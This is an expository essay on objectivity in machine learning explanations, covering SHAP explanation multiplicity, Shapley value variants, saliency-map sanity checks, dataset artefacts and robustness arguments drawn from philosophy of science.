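# Objectivity in explanations of machine learning models: the problem of presenting one of several equally good explanations as the correct one

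## What is being explained, and what objectivity means here

An explanation of a machine learning model is an account of why the model produces its outputs, or of what it has learned from its training data. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use such explanations to justify decisions, and scientists use them to learn about what the model predicts. Often several explanations are available for the same case, and they can be equally good by every standard anyone applies. A problem arises when someone presents one of them as the correct explanation.

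*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example from lending. A credit-risk model rejects an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. An explanation program lists the facts about her that weighed most in the decision, including the amount of credit she requested and her existing credit lines. A second run on the same model and application lists her savings, checking account and credit history instead. The lists differ because the program estimates each fact's contribution by random sampling, and both runs are valid by the program's own rules. If the bank sends Alice only the first list, she may decide to ask for a smaller loan, with no way of knowing that a second list might have led her to build up savings instead.

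Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, treats such cases as a threat to objectivity in a fairly narrow sense. Before discussing whether explanations are good or bad, he asks what they are supposed to explain, which philosophers call the explanandum.

### Models and kinds of explanation

A model here is a function that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes how models are usually made. Developers collect data from some system in the world, such as records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The developers hold back part of the data and consider the model successful if it is accurate on that part too. This tests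 only accuracy, so a model can pass regardless of how its calculations relate to the circumstances that led people to repay.

Some models wear their explanation on the outside. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher, Laura, who uses real records from Portuguese schools to predict mathematics grades (on a scale of 0 to 20) from grades in Portuguese. She gets a linear model:

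predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so an average student gets a prediction of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77. This is an interpretable model. Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the attributes, and the mean squared error on held-back data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the extra attributes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the type of model. The network's parameters, however, no longer represent anything about students. A high value of one parameter may raise a predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the others. Neural networks like this one and large ensembles of decision trees are the standard examples of black-box models.

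People usually explain a black box with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Hancox-Li uses the term only for explanations taken from a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the black box. Others use it more broadly, to include feature attributions such as Alice's lists, which give each input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. The program that produced Alice's lists belongs to the SHAP family of methods, which estimate each input's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods measure associations. They need further assumptions, which seldom hold, to show what would happen if someone changed an input.

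A local explanation concerns a single output, while a global explanation concerns the model's whole range of inputs and outputs. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, Alice would have got the loan if she had asked for 20% less.

### Four things to explain

Hancox-Li sets out a chain that runs from the world to the data, from the data to the model, and from the model to its output. Explanations differ in how much of the chain they cover. He distinguishes four explananda and calls the list incomplete:

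1. How the model behaves in the neighbourhood of one input. A local explanation covers only the link between data and output, and only for Alice and applicants very like her.
2. How the model turns inputs into outputs in general. This takes in the model's own structure, and an interpretable model normally supplies the answer directly.
3. Why a given input led to a given outcome, and what change would have led to another. Counterfactual explanations do this while leaving the model's mechanism out.
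4. How the model captures real patterns in the data. Here the whole chain is in play, including the world at the far end. In the loan case the question is what it is about people's circumstances that goes with default, and whether the model has latched on to it.

Only the fourth concerns what lies behind the data. Hancox-Li thinks much of the literature assumes this goal without stating it, and Freiesleben and colleagues similarly complain that current methods conflate auditing a model with drawing scientific inferences from it. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that most explanation techniques aim at the model's inner processes, though structure in the data is an equally legitimate target.

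The distinction matters in practice because an explanation can succeed at explaining one thing and fail at explaining another. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing Shapley values. Both need the model's average output when only some inputs are known, but they fill in the missing inputs differently. The interventional version ignores correlations between the known and missing inputs, while the observational version fills in values that tend to occur with the known ones. For a linear model, the interventional value of input *i* is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the input's coefficient times its distance from the average, so an input that the model does not use gets zero. The observational version can give such an input credit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age,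 income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it still received observational credit because it correlates with inputs that were.

They then trained a model to predict default using loan records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each version, reset up to ten of the top-ranked inputs to the average, one after another, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced much larger falls. Someone in Alice's position who wants a different score should therefore prefer it, although a real applicant cannot change some inputs, such as her age.

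The result reversed when the goal was discovery. Using real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, so they knew the right answer. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one. Their sparse linear model tended to pick a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others, and the observational version spread the credit back over the group. These are linear models and a simulated response, so they show that the choice can matter but not how often it does. The two sides are still called *true to the model* and *true to the data*, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes a tension between them, with drawbacks to each. The interventional approach queries the model about combinations of facts that never occur, while the observational one inherits any error in the estimate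 of which facts go together.

So a list could show Alice exactly what would change her score and still leave her with the wrong idea of why people default. She may also want to know why the bank used this model and not another that would have decided otherwise, which neither version explains. Räz points out that a counterfactual explanation doesn't answer this question, because it holds the model fixed and describes how the applicant would have to differ.

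### The definition and the two conditions

Hancox-Li defines objectivity as "the degree to which an ML explanation sheds light on patterns in the world", so it concerns the fourth explanandum. On his account, objectivity is threatened when several candidate explanations are equal or almost equal on the other criteria (a tie) and somebody presents only one of them as the correct explanation.

The other criteria depend on the purpose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts the properties researchers have proposed into four groups: fidelity to the model, compactness, stability when the input changes slightly, and even quality across inputs and groups of people. Rival explanations can match on all of these, and they can come from one model, as with Alice, or from several. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) describes neural networks that perform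 about equally well and differ only in the random seed used in training, yet yield inconsistent explanations. Such cases are not unusual. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), data on who repaid fit many mutually incompatible models equally well, and so does what lenders already know.

A tie does no damage by itself, since the bank could show Alice both lists. Hancox-Li finds it plausible that ties between models arise when inputs interact in complicated ways, so that one input or combination can make the same contribution as another. If so, the rival explanations are different views of one phenomenon, and people learn more about the world from a summary of them than from any single one. A tie also does no harm to an engineer who only wants to check that the model's arithmetic works as expected and draws no conclusion about borrowers.

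Presenting one explanation as correct is good practice if it clearly does better than its rivals or if background knowledge rules them out. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that people can contest a decision when equally good models disagree, but it allows that this argument fails if the decision maker has good reason to think the chosen model is better. An explanation without rivals may still be wrong about the world, for example because the data were bad, but disclosing alternatives would not have helped.

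When both conditions hold, the audience is liable to mistake somebody's choice for a fact about the world. In Hancox-Li's example, which uses data on criminal reoffending, the almost equally accurate models that give more importance to race give less to criminal history. If someone picks a model in which race hardly matters and presents its explanation as the correct one, people will conclude that race hardly matters. The second condition seems to be common in practice. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), typical audits evaluate the chosen model's accuracy and report its SHAP values, but don't check whether another accurate model would yield a different explanation of the same decision.

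An explanation can be correct about the model, as when a bank uses a simple scoring formula and tells Alice how the formula produced her score. Hancox-Li allows that this is sometimes enough, for instance for data scientists who know that developers discard other good models along the way. He thinks it is not enough for an applicant, who will probably hear the explanation as a justification. Objectivity is threatened here, though not necessarily lost, because the explanation the bank happened to choose may describe a real pattern, but the way the bank chose it gives Alice no reason to think so.

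### Other meanings of the word

Räz also discusses the objectivity of explanations, but his two worries are different, and he thinks no one can fully avoid either. The first is that explanations depend on the individual audience. People have to be able to grasp an explanation, and if each recipient's grasp decides whether it counts as one, explanation becomes subjective. The second is that explanations become less faithful to the facts. The complete history of a single output, including the training data and every parameter, is far too large for anyone to take in, so explainers leave some things out and deliberately distort others. Räz asks them to at least label the distortions, and observes that the labels often disappear in later work.

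A bank could meet both of Räz's criteria and still fall short of Hancox-Li's. Suppose it prints its full scoring formula on every refusal letter. All readers get the same text, and it describes the model exactly. But if a hundred other formulas using different facts predict repayment just as well, readers still learn little about why people default.

Objectivity has had many other meanings over the centuries, which Hancox-Li sets aside with a reference to Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's history of the concept. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) later reject one of these meanings, the ideal of a single correct "view from nowhere", and argue that knowledge always reflects the social position of the knower. This departs from his earlier position less than it may seem, because they still accept that some views are less false than others, and one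 can want explanations to track patterns in the world while denying that exactly one explanation does.

### Real patterns

The phrase "real patterns" comes from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Hancox-Li uses it loosely, to mean large-scale regularities rather than microscopic ones. These regularities need not be causal, since a shared cause may make two facts go together.

By Dennett's own test, which is based on compression, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the one that lists every bit, whether or not anyone ever finds it. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, printed as alternating bars of ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few stray dots. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits, while "alternating bars of ten, except for dots 57, 88 and so on" takes far fewer. As more stray dots are added, the list of exceptions grows,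 and eventually the description that uses bars is no shorter than the dot-by-dot one.

Dennett argues that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real in this sense. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Both beat the odds and get rich, and Dennett concludes that no deeper fact settles which pattern is the right one. So equally good explanations may all be true, and calling one of them *the* correct explanation can be a mistake even when it describes something real.

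McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, goes much further. Any dataset is the sum of any chosen pattern and a remainder, so every dataset contains infinitely many patterns. Scientists routinely make use of this. Oceanographers, for example, find in one set of sea-surface heights an ellipsoid due to the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and local variations due to tides, currents and weather. McAllister argues that no available criterion, including Dennett's, separates the patterns that correspond to structures in the world from those that do not, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are. If he is right, requiring explanations to shed light on patterns in the world would not rule out any explanation.

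But McAllister asks which patterns reveal the world's structures before anyone knows what those structures are, so he rules out using any knowledge of them. A lender can use such knowledge, including what economists already know about debt, and can check whether a regularity still holds for next year's borrowers. Dennett's test alone would not be enough for the lender, though, because regularities in borrowers' lives and in how the bank collected its records both make the data shorter to describe.

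## Telling patterns in the world from artefacts

A bank that finds a pattern in its records still has to work out where it came from. An artefact is a feature of an explanation that comes from the explanation method, the particular trained model, or the way the data was collected, rather than from the world. A check that exposes one source will often miss the others. Running the method on an untrained network can expose an artefact of the method, and retraining the model can expose an artefact of the model. But retraining can miss an artefact of data collection, because the new model learns from the same data.

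### Artefacts of the method

Saliency maps are feature attributions for images. They highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision, and researchers often chose between methods by how convincing the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right map. It computes a map for a trained network, then replaces the network's parameters with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned in training.

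They tried this on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one version they randomised the network from the output downwards, in 17 steps for Inception, until nothing trained remained. The simplest map, the gradient, measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It changed clearly as they randomised more of the network, and so did the map from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Those pictures stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

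With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps. But the rank correlation with the original map, calculated with positive and negative signs included, fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply something like a gradient by the image, so the image shows through even when the gradient is noise.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers give the example of a map of a CT scan. If the map stays the same after someone shuffles the diagnoses among the scans, it wasn't explaining the link between scan and diagnosis. They compare such maps to the output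 of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines objects without using any model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later narrowed these conclusions. It pointed out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it too, and similar maps for the trained and random networks can then both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should respond to something different from a random one. In one task, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the item from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. It passed these tests, as did the plain gradient.

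Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the scoring in these checks can favour random noise. A common score for the similarity of two maps contains the factor (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, which lowers the similarity score, so a method that outputs random noise appears to respond strongly to changes in the network. They also argue that when only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers still filter out the same parts of the image, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred regions of an image to see which ones affected the prediction, guided backpropagation identified the important regions better than the plain gradient did.

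Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies even at the end of Adebayo and colleagues' procedure, where every layer was random and the argument about lower layers no longer applies. The test therefore seems a poor way to rank methods or to reject one altogether. It is still informative about a particular map, since a map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network gives no evidence of anything learned in training.

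Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random parameters. Another language model described each feature in words, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, particularly for the larger ones. These usual scores did not reflect a difference in the features themselves. Features from random models tended to respond to a single word or word fragment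 at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but froze part of each autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried accounted for about 71% of the variance in these data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

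*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends routinely comparing findings with those from a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had deliberately left out a correction for running many statistical tests. The paper calls passing this test a low bar. A pass shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, which may still have little to do with the world.

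### Artefacts of the trained model

Training a neural network usually begins from random numbers, and some of what the finished network does depends on them. McCormick (2026) demonstrates this in *Position* with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's pea plants. Mendel crossed plants with round yellow peas and plants with wrinkled green ones. All the offspring had round yellow peas, but when he crossed these with each other, all four combinations of shape and colour appeared in the next generation, in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1.

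McCormick simulated 6,000 plants of that last generation and trained 60 small neural networks to predict a plant's peas from those of its parents. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random numbers. He then had each network predict the offspring of a round-yellow plant crossed with a wrinkled-green one, the kind of what-if question that counterfactual explanations address. The training data contained no such cross, so each network had to extrapolate.

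Every network returned a single probability for each of the four types of pea. McCormick added up the absolute differences between each network's four probabilities and the average of all the networks. This total averaged 0.189 for all 60 networks and 0.095 for those whose error on held-back data was almost as low as the best network's. A difference of 0.095 is like moving nearly five percentage points from one type of pea to another. Someone who trained only one network would have no sign that its answer depended partly on chance in training.

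When he added other crosses to the data, including the one he was asking about, and labelled each cross, the distances fell to 0.095 for all the networks and 0.029 for the near-best ones. He changed the labels and the range of crosses together, so the simulation doesn't show how much each contributed. It is also a small example built to make a point, but it shows that equally accurate networks can agree about the cases in the data and disagree about a case outside them. People asking for an explanation often care about a case of the second kind.

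### Artefacts of the dataset

A model can learn its data correctly and still mislead people about the world. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, retells a well-known case that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could decide whom to treat first. The model was very accurate, but it rated patients with a history of asthma as low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew this and had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate.

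Neither of the checks described so far would have caught this. The association was in the records, so other accurate models trained on them would probably find it too, and a good explanation method would report it faithfully. More records from the same hospital wouldn't help if its doctors kept treating asthmatics the same way. The association would disappear if the hospital handed the decision to the model, because asthmatics would no longer get the care that had been keeping them alive. To detect an artefact like this, people need data from places with different practices, or somebody who knows how the hospital works.

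Whether to call the association an artefact depends on what someone uses it to claim. Asthmatics who received that care did die less often, so the association is a real pattern in what happened to those patients. It becomes an artefact when someone takes it as a fact about how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma.

Researchers have also planted such associations on purpose. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) reproduces an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained an image classifier on photographs in which every wolf, and nothing else, stood in snow. The classifier then mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow behind it. An explanation that highlights the snow correctly identifies what the classifier relied on, but not what distinguishes wolves from huskies.

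### Shapley values and absent inputs

Shapley values show how a choice inside the explanation method determines whether the result describes the model alone or also the data. Suppose a model has n inputs. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

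where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when input i becomes known as well. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.

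The formula does not specify how to compute v(S). The interventional version draws the absent inputs independently of the known ones, and the observational version draws them conditionally on the known ones.

Take the model f(x) = x₁, which has two inputs and ignores the second. Suppose the inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and each follows a standard normal distribution, so each has a mean of 0. The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the model outputs 1.

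| Known inputs | v(S), absent inputs drawn independently | v(S), absent inputs drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ is known and x₁ is not. There, x₁ averages 0 if it is drawn independently of x₂, but 0.8 if it is drawn from cases with x₂ = 1.

With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each gets half the weight:

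- Independent: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
- Conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6, and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

The independent values describe the model, which uses only x₁, while the conditional values also depend on the population. For a correlation of ρ, the conditional values are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. If the same model were applied to people whose inputs were uncorrelated, they would change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0, and the independent values would stay the same.

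Conditional values reflect patterns in the data, including artefacts of the dataset, so they do not necessarily describe the world. The 0.4 reflects only that x₂ is associated with x₁, whatever the reason. If a pneumonia model used admission to intensive care as an input and ignored asthma, the conditional values would still attribute some of a patient's good prospects to asthma, because asthma and intensive care are associated in the records.

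### Faithful to what?

Watson approaches the dispute between *true to the model* and *true to the data* as a philosopher and calls the underlying problem "ambiguous fidelity". He argues that everyone agrees explanations should be faithful, but that people often don't specify what explanations should be faithful to.

His example is Jack, a patient with no symptoms whom an algorithm diagnoses with a rare disease. When Jack asks why, he may be asking about the algorithm or about his own body. Questions about the algorithm are comparatively easy if people can query it freely and it isn't changing, because they can alter one input at a time and watch the output. Questions about Jack's body are much harder. Even if lowering his recorded heart rate changes the diagnosis, heart rate may only be a stand-in for some biological process that nobody measured, and a patient with the altered data may be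 biologically impossible.

Several groups have proposed conditional Shapley values as an improvement on the original SHAP method, which Janzing and colleagues defend. Watson thinks each side is right about a different question. If Jack suspects the algorithm misdiagnosed him because of his race, he needs to know what the algorithm does, and the original method, which draws inputs independently, is appropriate. If his doctor trusts the algorithm and hopes it has picked up an unknown marker of the disease, she needs conditional values, which account for how the inputs are related.

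Independent draws can mislead even someone who is interested in the model. Watson takes an example from Hooker and Mentch, in which a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy. A related method measures an input's importance by how much worse the predictions get when its values are shuffled among people. Shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men, on which the model may do badly because its training data included none. Pregnancy can then appear important even if it has no bearing on the outcome.

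Watson's solution is less clear than it looks because "conditional" covers two different things. He defines a conditional test as a test of whether an input is still associated with the outcome once all the other inputs are known. Suppose the outcome in the worked example is simply x₁. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds nothing, so a conditional test would find x₂ unimportant. Yet x₂ has a conditional Shapley value of 0.4. A scientist therefore has to decide whether she is looking for every input associated with the outcome or only for those that add information the other inputs don't provide. Jack's doctor would probably want both, and she would need more than either to know what treatment would do.

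### What a claim about the world requires

An explanation can pass the tests for the method and the model and still describe only the measured quantities. Scientists are usually interested in what underlies them. Heart rate, for example, is a proxy for processes in the body, and a pea's appearance is a proxy for the plant's hereditary factors. McCormick argues that proxies alone are generally compatible with many different mechanisms. He calls a question about the mechanism *identified* when every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions implies the same answer.

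The pea plants show how a question can fail this test. In Mendel's account, each plant passes on one of its two factors for shape and one of its two factors for colour. An alternative account leaves out heredity and treats shape and colour as independent coin flips, each with a 3/4 chance of the dominant form, round or yellow. A plant is then round and yellow with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the four types occur in the ratio 9:3:3:1, as Mendel's account also predicts. More offspring from the same cross can't distinguish the two accounts, but crossing a plant that carries both forms of each factor with a wrinkled-green one can, because Mendel's account then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coin-flip account still predicts 9:3:3:1.

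McCormick also proves that when two mechanisms produce the same data but imply different answers, any procedure that uses only the data is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. The procedure behaves the same way under both mechanisms, and any answer it gives is right for at most one, so its two error probabilities add up to at least 1. Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't lower these bounds.

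He asks for three things before anyone claims to have found a mechanism:

- assumptions about the mechanism itself, such as Mendel's rule that plants pass on discrete factors
- assumptions about measurement, meaning how the hidden factors produce what people observe
- data in which the rival mechanisms would look different, for example from an experiment or from places with other practices

Accurate prediction and practical success cannot replace these. McCormick's example is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells predicted outbreaks, and the sanitary reforms the theory inspired often improved health. But dirty water and crowded housing also spread germs, so the same observations also fit germ theory. Scientists could tell the two theories apart only with new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons of water sources and laboratory cultures of microbes.

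McCormick accepts that this standard would be too strict for all research, since useful science often goes ahead on partial evidence. He therefore applies it only to people who claim a general mechanism that would hold up under intervention. Others can report what they have ruled out and what remains possible. He also wants anyone who settles on the simplest mechanism to declare their preference for simplicity as an assumption.

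Hancox-Li's standard is weaker, because the patterns he counts as real need not be causal. For example, Laura found that students with better grades in Portuguese tend to do better in mathematics. To claim this as a pattern among students, she mainly needs records representative of those students and a result that doesn't depend on one method or one training run. Before claiming that Portuguese lessons would raise mathematics grades, she would have to rule out other explanations, such as that hard-working students do well in both subjects. An explanation can therefore be objective in Hancox-Li's sense even if it can't be used to work out what to change.

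### When the standard applies

Hancox-Li thinks it matters most that explanations reflect real patterns when people use them to form hypotheses or improve a model, though he doesn't require this of every explanation. Doctors, for example, can combine patterns from a simple model with what they know about causes to find new ideas to investigate. They can investigate only a few, so they have reason to prefer patterns that don't just result from picking one model out of hundreds.

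Developers also use explanations of a model's current version to improve it, by deciding which inputs to process differently, how to combine them and what other data to collect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, two computer scientists who studied unstable explanations, suggested that these may be good enough for debugging. Hancox-Li replies that this depends on what debugging includes. He accepts the suggestion for checking a model's arithmetic, but would not expect an explanation with no connection to real patterns to show an engineer how to make the model more accurate.

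An explanation that highlights an artefact can still be useful, as the husky example suggests. The highlighted snow teaches a developer nothing about wolves, but it shows her what is wrong with the training photographs. She can recognise the problem because she already knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. When nobody knows the right answer in advance, as with the rare disease, an artefact is much harder to recognise, so Hancox-Li's requirement matters more.

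A more basic objection is that most machine learning models are predictive, not causal. The arguments for looking for real patterns come from the study of scientific models, which are usually meant to represent causes. If a model is built only to predict, perhaps nobody should expect its explanation to reflect how the world works. Hancox-Li takes the description of models as purely predictive from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

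He replies that even people who care only about prediction benefit from knowing how inputs are related in reality, because it helps them predict better. He also doubts that the line between predictive and causal models is so sharp. A decision tree can reveal that two inputs interact strongly, even though few things in the world come about through a process that resembles one, and researchers can then study the interaction by other means. Physicists similarly use simplified models as hints towards a more fundamental theory. Finally, some philosophers hold that some good explanations cite no causes, such as those that appeal to constraints on a system, and these are also about the world.

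The reply works for the uses that Hancox-Li has in mind. A doctor who noticed from a model that asthmatics with pneumonia were surviving unusually often could ask why, and might discover how much intensive care was helping them. She would have learned something even though the model represented no causes. The reply is much weaker for people who act directly on an explanation. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because the model rated them low risk would be relying on a causal claim, which in this case is false.

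## Why agreement between methods counts as evidence

If several methods lead to the same explanation, that is some reason to think it describes a real pattern, because an artefact of one method or training run is unlikely to reappear when someone uses a different method or retrains the model. Hancox-Li takes this argument from a long debate about scientific models, which began in population biology.

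### From population biology to explanations

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, asked how biologists can learn anything from models they know to be false. A faithful model of several species living and evolving together might need 100 simultaneous differential equations. Some of its parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, and nobody could solve the equations or make sense of the solution. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and checking whether they all lead to similar results. He summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and used the term "robust theorem" for a result that the models share.

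One of his robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two kinds of environment and from another with a continuous range. Both models work out what would be best for a species and ignore inheritance, so he added a third with a single gene in two variants, which also supported the theorem.

He also gave an example of a result that two models share and that he didn't trust, namely that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. It follows from the logistic equation,

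dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. A high r makes a population grow faster when it is below K, but it also makes it crash faster when it is above K, which nobody intended r to mean. A model of many predators and prey gives the same result, and Levins traced both results to this unintended property. If some animals also die from outside predation, at a rate of px, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which goes up with r, so the result is reversed. The two models had agreed because they shared a flaw.

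The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the argument beyond models. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, describe his view that a result is more likely to be real if independent measurements, experiments or mathematical derivations lead to it. The best-known example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Scientists arrived at the same figure in many different ways, which would be a remarkable coincidence if molecules didn't exist.

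Kuorikoski and colleagues study *derivational robustness*, which a result has if it follows from several different sets of modelling assumptions. They discuss Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. For mathematical convenience, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Other economists later replaced this with a more ordinary transport cost and also changed the assumptions about what consumers want. They still found that industry gathers in one region when transport is cheap, economies of scale are large and firms have strong market power. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the melting assumption. But when economists added a cost for transporting farm produce, industry stayed spread out if that cost was high. Kuorikoski and colleagues count this as discovering another factor that affects whether industry gathers.

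Hancox-Li calls an explanation robust if people can reach it in several ways that are at least partly independent, for example by using several models that predict about equally well. Computer scientists often use the same word for input stability, a property of a single explanation method.

### Three reasons to trust a robust explanation

Hancox-Li's first reason is that agreement makes an explanation less dependent on doubtful assumptions. A simple linear model assumes that each extra pound of debt adds the same amount to an applicant's risk score, while a decision tree assumes that the risk jumps at certain thresholds. Both assumptions are probably false. But if existing debt is the strongest predictor of default in both models, that finding doesn't depend on either assumption.

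Robustness also protects against errors in the data, but only small ones. If Alice's explanation stays the same when her recorded income changes slightly, an error of that size doesn't matter. This protection doesn't require a second method.

The remaining reason is that several independent methods are less likely to all be wrong than any one of them is alone. A method with several steps can fail at any of them, so each step adds to the risk. If three independent steps each go wrong 10% of the time, the method fails about 27% of the time. But when separate methods reach the same answer, that answer is wrong only if every method has failed, so their error probabilities multiply. Three independent methods that are each wrong 30% of the time are all wrong only 2.7% of the time. Hancox-Li concludes that several somewhat unreliable methods can together give a fairly reliable result.

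### How much agreement is worth

The 2.7% is the chance, before anyone sees the answers, that all three methods will be wrong. Someone who already knows that they agree needs a different figure. Suppose the methods each give a yes-or-no answer to whether existing debt goes with default among borrowers in general. Each is right with probability 0.7, whichever answer is true, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the methods err independently in the sense Kuorikoski and colleagues require: once it is settled whether the claim is true, one method's success or failure makes no difference to the chances of the others. If all three answer yes, the probability that the claim is true is

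0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93

The remaining chance of error is about 7%. This is more than 2.7% because the cases in which the methods disagree no longer count, but it is still much lower than the 30% for one method alone. But the methods have to be better than chance. If each were right only half the time, the chance of error would stay at 50% no matter how many agreed.

Now suppose that 0.2 of each method's 0.3 error probability comes from a fault they all share. With probability 0.2, all three are wrong together. Otherwise, each still errs independently with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.875³ ≈ 0.536, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202. If they all answer yes, the claim is true with probability

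0.536 / (0.536 + 0.202) ≈ 0.73

The two extra methods have raised the probability only from 70% to 73%. Adding still more makes things worse:

| Number of methods, all answering yes | Probability if errors are independent | Probability with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% |
| 3 | 93% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 51% |

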